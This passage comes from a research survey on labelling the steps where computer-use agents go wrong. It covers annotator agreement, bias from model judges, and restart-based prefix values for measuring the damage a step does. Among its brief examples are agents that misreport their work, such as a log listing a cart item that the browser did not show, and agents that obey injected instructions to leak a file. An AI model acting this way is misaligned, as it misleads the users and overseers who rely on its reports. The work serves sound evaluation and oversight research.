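*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which an agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and Washington residents paid less, but the instruction gave neither the days of the visits nor the family's home state. Three participants noticed the changing prices, and between them they wanted to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. An annotator who expected one of these methods could mark a step wrong that another annotator would accept.

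Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to focus on the user's primary intent. If the user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, they assume that most users will be satisfied unless the instruction rules that out. This rule and Ning and colleagues' preference for "aligned" both make labels more consistent by settling doubtful cases in the agent's favour, so annotators will sometimes excuse an action that a particular user would have objected to.

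A user's own standard can also change during a task. Some participants in the aquarium study added requirements after seeing partial results. In another task, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". A label based on the original instruction would count the missing recipe as an error.

### Mistakes that the agent undoes

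Now suppose the agent notices the date immediately after step 3 and selects this year's report instead. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, step 3 would still be wrong, but the step that corrects it would be right, and later steps would no longer inherit the error. Step 3 would also be wrong under the definition in *CUARewardBench*, because selecting the wrong file lowered the chance of success. Wan and colleagues would mark step 3 correct, since they accept a detour from which the agent recovers.

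Qi and colleagues measured how common such recoveries are by having three annotators examine 50 failed runs by text-based agents. They counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it and cited evidence. This left 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run, of which 331 were not the critical error in their run. The agents later repaired 62% of those 331. Another 31% persisted to the end, and the remaining 7% were never repaired but had no later effect.

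These shares are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step was an error and only 0.38 on what happened to the error afterwards. Judging whether an error was repaired takes more reading, because the annotator has to find a later step that replaces the mistaken belief or action and check that nothing still depends on the mistake.

### Judging with hindsight

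If the report had been in Downloads, opening that folder at step 1 would have looked efficient. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, the label would then probably change from neutral to correct, even though the agent would have had the same information and made the same choice. Annotators can avoid this by judging only what the agent could know at the time, as Rosset and colleagues ask, or by not seeing the later screens, as in CORA's phone dataset.

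Annotators have more trouble finding the cause of a failure when they don't know what the run got wrong. Someone who doesn't know that Priya received last year's report may never look at the date column. Qi and colleagues therefore gave the annotators of TrajErrBench, their set of 486 failed runs, the correct task specification and the reasons each run had failed, including the failing tests for coding tasks.

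The annotators also saw the steps that three models had proposed as the critical error. Depending on the model, these proposals matched the final human label in 53% to 77% of customer-service runs and 31% to 56% of coding runs. The annotators therefore didn't simply copy one model, but the match rates don't show how often a proposal led two annotators to choose a step they would not have chosen on their own.

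### The first mistake or the one that mattered

Selecting the wrong report was the first mistake in the six-step run, but it did no harm until the agent clicked Send. Annotators could reasonably blame either step.

Annotators following *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would choose step 3. They trace the failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new causal error, leaving out steps that only inherit one. This is useful for repair, because restarting from step 5 would leave the wrong file selected. Step 5 would be more useful to someone deciding where an agent should ask for confirmation.

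Under Qi and colleagues' first test, a step contains a decisive error if replacing it with the right action, and then doing everything correctly, would have turned failure into success. In the six-step run, any of steps 1 to 5 passes this test, including the harmless look in Downloads. The annotators therefore also require that the step contain an explicit mistake that led to the failure, and if several steps qualify, they choose the earliest.

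The earliest mistake in a run is often a poor choice for the step to label as wrong. In one customer-service run, an agent changing a flight booking left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations at step 13. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin class for the whole booking. Payments kept failing from step 27 onwards. The annotators chose step 25, because the plan was impossible from that point whatever the agent did about payment. This run was a text conversation, but a person reading screenshots of a booking form would face the same choice.

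Some labelling schemes record the answers to these questions separately. For each unsafe run in Li, Luo and colleagues' *ATBench* (2026), annotators identify the earliest source of risk, the main unsafe behaviour and the main harm. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), annotators mark a span of steps as the source of an error, then separately record the evidence and how the error spread. A span suits cases where an agent gradually loses track of a requirement and no single click marks the change.

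### What the agreement figures cover

Published agreement figures are not directly comparable because annotators answered different questions about different material. The table includes *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers failures in teams of agents and reports Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Source | What annotators decided | What the figure covers | Agreement |
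|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, MisActBench | Whether a step was aligned, or how it was misaligned | Steps left after one person removed uninformative ones | Kappa 0.84 |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a step was correct, neutral or wrong | All 8,509 steps, with official solutions and model labels available | Kappa 0.77 |
| Rosset and colleagues, outcome | Whether the user's task was done | 106 web runs | Kappa 0.57 before seeing a model's verdict, 0.53 after |
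| Rosset and colleagues, process | Whether the agent worked well | The same runs, before seeing the verdict | Kappa 0.45 for a yes or no answer, 0.36 for scores split at 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step was the root cause | 204 failed desktop runs, before discussion | Same step in 85.8% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Where the failure began | Failed runs by teams of agents, before discussion | Alpha 0.64 |
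| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Which step was the critical error | 400 failed runs | Kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | Which step was the critical error | 86 of 110 failed runs | Kappa 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues, *ATBench* | The main unsafe behaviour in a run | 50 unsafe runs, compared with the final labels | 67.3% match |

The comparison within Rosset and colleagues' data is the most informative because the same people judged the same runs. They agreed less about how well the agent had worked than about whether it had finished. Part of this difference comes from converting process scores into verdicts with a 0.8 threshold. The two annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average, so they could largely agree about a run and still reach opposite verdicts.

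The ATBench figure measures agreement between each annotator and the finished labels for whole runs, not agreement among annotators. Annotators matched those labels 84.7% of the time on both the source of risk and the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on the unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to categories with similar meanings. "Improper tool use", for instance, includes trusting a tool's output too readily, which someone could also call poor planning.

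Zhang and colleagues' 85.8% agreement is high for locating a single step in a desktop run, but their annotators were checking diagnoses a model had proposed. Starting from the same proposal may have helped them agree, although they probably rejected many of the proposals, since the models tested in the paper found the human-labelled step in fewer than half the runs.

Discussion can remove disagreement from the final labels without making it clearer which step was wrong. The labels in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* are unanimous because the annotators talked until they agreed, so the alpha of 0.64 is a better guide to how often another person, working alone, would choose the same step.

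### Why filtering raises agreement

Qi and colleagues annotated 110 coding runs but kept only the 86 in which at least two of three annotators chose the same step. Three annotators form three pairs, so at least one pair had to agree in every run they kept. Across the 86 runs, 66.7% of pairs agreed. In the 24 discarded runs no pair did, which brings agreement across all 110 down to about 52%:

66.7% × 86/110 ≈ 52%

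A typical run has more than 100 steps to choose from, so annotators would rarely pick the same step by chance, and kappa would also be about 0.5 instead of 0.67.

The filter makes the benchmark easier to score, because a judge can't match a label that people couldn't agree on. But it probably also removes runs with several plausible causes, where a developer would most want help. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize a judge for confidently naming one step in such a run. The remaining runs are still hard for models. Qi and colleagues' method found the labelled step in 24% of them and the best directly prompted models in 17%, although the human annotators had information about the failure that the models did not.

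MisActBench's filter removed clicks on empty regions. Such a click could be a failed attempt to press a button or a pointless action, and the screenshot may not show which. Leaving these steps out probably prevents some disagreements among annotators, but an agent's monitor would still have to handle them. Ning and colleagues report that most of the remaining disagreements were about how serious a harm was.

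The mix of labels also affects kappa, even if people disagree equally often. Suppose two annotators agree on 92% of steps and have only two labels to choose from. If 44% of steps are misaligned, as in MisActBench, they would agree on about 51% by chance, and kappa is:

(0.92 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.84

If only 5% of steps are misaligned, two annotators would agree on 90.5% of steps by chance, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of about 0.16. MisActBench's high kappa therefore doesn't show that annotators would reach the same kappa on ordinary runs, where misaligned steps are rare.

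The same effect lowered kappa in Rosset and colleagues' data from 0.57 to 0.53 after the annotators saw a model's verdicts, even though they then disagreed about 18 of 106 outcomes instead of 22. They had changed many passes to fails, so the labels were less evenly balanced and more of the agreement could have arisen by chance.

### When annotators see a model's reasoning

Rosset and colleagues' annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verdict and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, the team's model judge, and could revise their answers. They changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

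One explanation is that the model found errors the annotators had missed. An annotator described a run in which the agent found the right list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, the agent said a UPS location offered services that appeared in none of the screenshots, and the annotator had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services. Anyone can check both errors against the record, so these corrections look sound.

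The other explanation is that the annotators deferred to the model. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved towards the model's verdict and one moved away. The annotators had just read a detailed argument for that verdict, and Rosset and colleagues don't report an independent review of the changed judgments. Complete deference is unlikely, because two annotators who copied the model would have agreed on every run.

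Both explanations probably account for some of the changes, but we can't tell from the data how many each one explains. Rosset and colleagues could separate them by showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasons and counting how many they accepted. Without that check, the revised labels are a poor test of the Universal Verifier, because its kappa with the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after they had read its reasoning, and some of that gain may come from persuasion.

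### How well people find errors in an agent's steps

All these rules assume that annotators notice the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this assumption in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows an agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised an agent on several tasks at once. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, but only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. In a pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

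The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a number, and the flowchart drew attention to the steps.

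For the third study, the team added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The extra evidence didn't help them catch more wrong answers, since the published averages imply that they approved 11 of the 24 with each interface. But they were more confident when they approved wrong answers with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old one. The samples are too small to measure this increase precisely.

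Programmers seem to have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in ways that weren't obvious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same study, reports that participants felt confident even though they missed the hidden flaws. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

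Trained annotators with written guidelines may do better than these participants, who had little time and were not labelling individual steps. But two annotators can agree on a label because both missed the same error, and that error would not show up in any agreement figure.

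## Checking a label by restarting the agent from that step

When annotators disagree about which step ruined a run, a researcher can test their answers by restoring the computer to its state just before the suspect step, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting how often it finishes the task. The researcher repeats this from the state just after the step. If the agent succeeds much less often from the second state, the step did damage. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* to check labels from model judges and one human annotator. Their agents fix software by typing commands and don't operate a graphical interface, so the results apply to computer-use agents only indirectly.

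### Prefix values

Let hₜ be the history of a run up to step *t*: the instruction, every action so far and everything the agent has seen in response. If the agent may take at most B steps, the prefix value of hₜ is

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, this agent, B − t steps left)

V(h₀) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run V is 0. The drop at step *t* is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

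The drops in V over a failed run add up to V(h₀), so each step can be given a share of the loss. A negative drop means the step improved the agent's chances. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest point from which V stays low for the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues count V as low when they can be 95% confident that it is no higher than 15%.

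The annotators of *CUARewardBench* judged such changes by eye. *ATLaS* (2025) describes an earlier method that measures them by sampling continuations and marks a step as critical if the difference in value exceeds 0.1.

### An example with 16 continuations

Take the invented run in which the agent sends Priya Nair last year's sales report. Suppose success means she receives this year's report and no other file, and a researcher runs 16 continuations from each point.

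| Point in the run | Successes | V | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 of 16 | 69% | |
| After step 1, opening Downloads | 11 of 16 | 69% | 0 points |
| After step 2, opening Documents | 10 of 16 | 63% | 6 points |
| After step 3, selecting last year's report | 4 of 16 | 25% | 38 points |
| After step 4, clicking Share | 3 of 16 | 19% | 6 points |
| After step 5, clicking Send | 0 of 16 | 0% | 19 points |

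Step 3 is the decisive step. In a quarter of the continuations after it, the agent notices the date and goes back. The point of no return comes after step 5, because nobody can unsend the file. None of the 16 continuations after step 5 succeeded, which puts the upper limit on V at 14.5%, just low enough to count as a point of no return.

With only 16 continuations on each side, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for V is 39% to 82% before step 3 and 10% to 49% after it, and the interval for the drop is about 3 to 62 points. If the step made no difference, a drop at least this large would still occur about 4% of the time. Doubling the sample to 32 continuations on each side, with the same success rates, would narrow the interval for the drop to about 13 to 56 points.

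Small drops are much harder to measure. A researcher would need about 300 continuations on each side to detect a fall from 50% to 40% four times out of five. The largest of several noisy drops also tends to look bigger than it is, so the step that appears decisive needs extra continuations before anyone relies on it.

### What the coding study found

Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. The agent had up to 100 steps per run and succeeded in 68% of runs. A failed run is informative only if the agent sometimes solves the task, so Shen and colleagues took failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight runs.

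To restore a state, they re-ran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and compared the output and changed files with the record. They dropped any run that differed. Of 94 runs, 70 (74%) passed. Most of the rest printed values that change on every run, such as random tokens.

The main agent's results cover 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations each. The four main judges, all OpenAI models, read each run and either named its earliest mistake or answered "no mistake". They gave 162 labels and 26 "no mistake" answers. The team ran eight continuations at regular points along a run, added more where V seemed to fall, and ran at least 16 on each side of every step these judges had labelled.

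| Labeller | Labels | Before the decisive step | On it | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | No measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 26 of 34 |
| Four judges together | 162 | 67 | 7 | 45 | 43 | 107 of 162 |
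| Human annotator | 23 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 of 10 tested |

The success rate did not drop at 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%), and it dropped by 20 points or more at only nine. Seven labels matched the decisive step or fell within the short interval that contained it. These seven came from only three runs, and six came from the two GPT-6 judges, which usually give the same answer.

In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 6, it searched for a different part of the code because it had decided the fault was there. The search didn't change any code, but 9 of 32 continuations from just before it succeeded, compared with 0 of 32 from just after. Three judges labelled step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 labelled step 49, a test run that passed. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the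 agent's first edit to the code.

The human annotator, who had a software-engineering background, read 30 of the failed runs and ten successful ones without knowing which were which. They found no mistake in seven of the failed runs and labelled a step in each of the other 23. Two of those labels were on the decisive step. The team had continuations from before and after ten of the labelled steps, and the success rate didn't drop at five of them. Ten steps are too few to say whether the person did better than the models, but the person flagged only one of the ten successful runs, while each GPT-6 judge flagged eight.

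The team also analysed 60 failed runs of a second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The success rate did not drop at 63% of the labels tested, and 14 of the judges' 240 answers named the decisive step. Because 58% of this agent's continuations ended when it ran out of steps, its results are weaker evidence of where it went wrong.

### How much the mismatch proves

Some of the 107 labels may mark steps that did a little damage. If a step lowered V from 50% to 40%, running 16 continuations from before it and 16 from after it would still show no drop about a third of the time. Other labels mark steps taken after the agent could no longer recover, when V was already too low to fall much. Few labeled steps showed a drop of 20 points or more, which is stronger evidence that the judges rarely picked a step that did much damage.

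The fact that few labels name the decisive step is weaker evidence, because the method often can't find that step. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their measurements, they found the same decisive step only 28% of the time, and one within three steps of it 47% of the time. Each GPT-6 judge came within three steps on 32% of the runs, GPT-5.5 on 11% and o3 on 4%. In four of the 47 runs, the published decisive step comes after the point of no return. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so it makes little sense to ask for one decisive step in those runs.

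The judges also had a different task, which was to find the earliest step that was wrong given what the agent knew and that contributed to the failure. An early error can meet that description without causing the largest drop. The search at step 6 of the Matplotlib run caused a large drop, but a reader could reasonably call the search itself harmless and blame the reasoning behind it.

A real mistake can cause no drop in V if the agent nearly always makes it. V(hₜ₋₁) averages over everything the agent might do next, including its usual errors. Suppose an agent always selects the first file in a list, and the first file is last year's report, which is the wrong one. Its chance of success is already low before it clicks, so the click barely changes V. An annotator would still be right to call the click wrong, and a developer would want to know about it. The drop measures whether an action was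 worse than the agent's average behaviour at that point, not whether a better action was available.

Shen and colleagues also examined whether a system could use the labels to decide when to abandon a run and start again. They define the restart point as the earliest step at which starting over with the remaining steps would have a success rate at least ten percentage points higher than continuing. They estimate that restarting there would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts at the measured restart points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

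However, the comparison with the judges depends on assuming, for the restart point only, that the system never restarts a run that was going to succeed. The judges' figures include the harm from flagging successful runs. On failed runs alone, restarting at either GPT-6 judge's label would give 32% success, compared with 29% at the measured restart point. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would give 37%. The judges' main weakness here is that they find mistakes in successful runs. The restart figures provide little evidence about whether the judges pick the right step in failed runs.

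### Restoring a graphical session

Re-running commands works fairly well for coding agents, but replaying clicks depends on windows opening in the same place and at the same speed. Bang and colleagues kept only 64.4% of their cases after a three-replay check. They also point out that two screenshots can be identical even when the underlying states differ, for example if a configuration file has changed.

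The same paper includes an experiment close to the one this method requires. For 83 failed desktop runs, a model picked the step where EvoCUA-32B first went wrong. The agent made five attempts from the step before that error and five from the beginning of the task. Resuming just before the error gave a higher chance of at least one success than starting over, especially when only the first one or two attempts counted. This suggests that the earlier steps were worth keeping. The experiment doesn't test the label itself, because no attempts started just after the labelled error.

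A virtual-machine snapshot avoids replaying the clicks. It saves the disk, the memory and the state of the processor, so that open windows and half-finished dialogs return as they were. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, used snapshots to compare possible actions on real desktop software. At each step:

1. The agent proposes up to three actions.
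2. The system takes a snapshot and gives each action its own virtual machine with a private copy.
3. Each machine loads its copy, repairs the network connections that the restore has broken, and waits for the screen to settle.
4. The machine carries out its action and may continue for up to three steps in all.
5. A model compares the resulting screens and chooses an action, which the system then performs on the main machine.

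In one task, the agent had to travel to Neptune in the astronomy program Celestia, and its tutorial gave three ways to do this. Each was tried on a separate copy of the environment. Pressing G jumped to the dwarf planet Gonggong in a list, and double-clicking expanded a list of Neptune's moons. Only right-clicking opened a menu with the command to travel to Neptune. An annotator looking at the screenshot taken before these actions could easily have approved all three.

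These short look-aheads don't estimate V, because the branches stop after a few steps and a model judges the screens. The gains were also small. With Qwen3-VL-32B and a 50-step limit, looking two real steps ahead raised success from 47.4% to 50.6%. When the agent had a tutorial for the task, success was 58.0% with three-step look-ahead and 57.4% without look-ahead, which is not a significant difference. In many failures, the model was shown the true outcome but misjudged whether the task was finished. Running each branch to the end and checking the result with a script would avoid relying on that judgement.

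Snapshots reproduced the live session well. Nguyen and colleagues compared 237,709 states and found that 0.97% differed between the copy and the main machine. In a sample of about 40 mismatches, roughly 70% were changes to web pages, such as a different advert, and the rest were differences in how programs ran. For instance, installing Spotify took four seconds on one machine and more than five on the other. They left out nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or triggered websites' bot detection, so the low rate doesn't cover the hardest cases.

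Random timing differences need not spoil an estimate of V, because V averages over them. Lasting changes are more serious. If a shop sells out of an item after the first set of continuations, the second set will do worse even if the step being checked was harmless. Alternating continuations from the two states would spread the effect of such changes more evenly.

Snapshots also don't cover other people's servers. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agents' training runs after a crash, divides an agent's environment into files, running programs and external systems. Its checkpoints restore the first two, and a sandbox stops the agent from changing the third. If an agent sends a real email or places a real order, restoring its computer doesn't undo either, and sixteen continuations could then send 16 more emails. Researchers therefore need a copy of the mail server or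 shop that they can reset too.

Ordinary snapshot tools are also poorly suited to frequent branching. *TClone* (2026) notes that they are designed mainly for backup, moving machines and recovering from faults. In *OS-Wizard* (2026), each new branch from a saved desktop writes its changes to a separate layer, so the saved disk stays intact and can be reused.

### Cost, and what V leaves out

Checking one label takes 32 continuations if there are 16 on each side, and mapping a whole run takes far more. If a graphical agent needed 20 minutes per continuation, 331 continuations for one failed run would use about 110 hours of machine time, although many could run in parallel. The study's judges cost $53 in total. PRO-CUA (He et al.) avoids running continuations during training by having a model score proposed actions without executing them, but this doesn't show what the actions do.

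The result also applies only to the agent and step limit tested. A stronger agent might recover from the same click, and a continuation that runs out of steps counts as a failure, as 31% did for the main coding agent. When Shen and colleagues gave continuations the full 100 steps in ten test runs, the step that appeared decisive moved later in four of them. A measured drop is therefore a poor permanent label in a dataset meant for testing other agents.

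V also depends on what counts as success. If a script checks only the real Priya's mailbox, V stays at 100% when the agent also sends the March report to the lookalike address. A better script would fail any run that leaks the file, so V would usually fall to zero at that click.

Even that script would not turn V into an action trust label, because an honest mistake can lower V, while obeying an injected instruction to click an advert may leave it unchanged. If an agent almost always sends the report to the lookalike address once it has seen the stranger's message, V under the better script is already close to zero before the click, so the leak would barely lower it.
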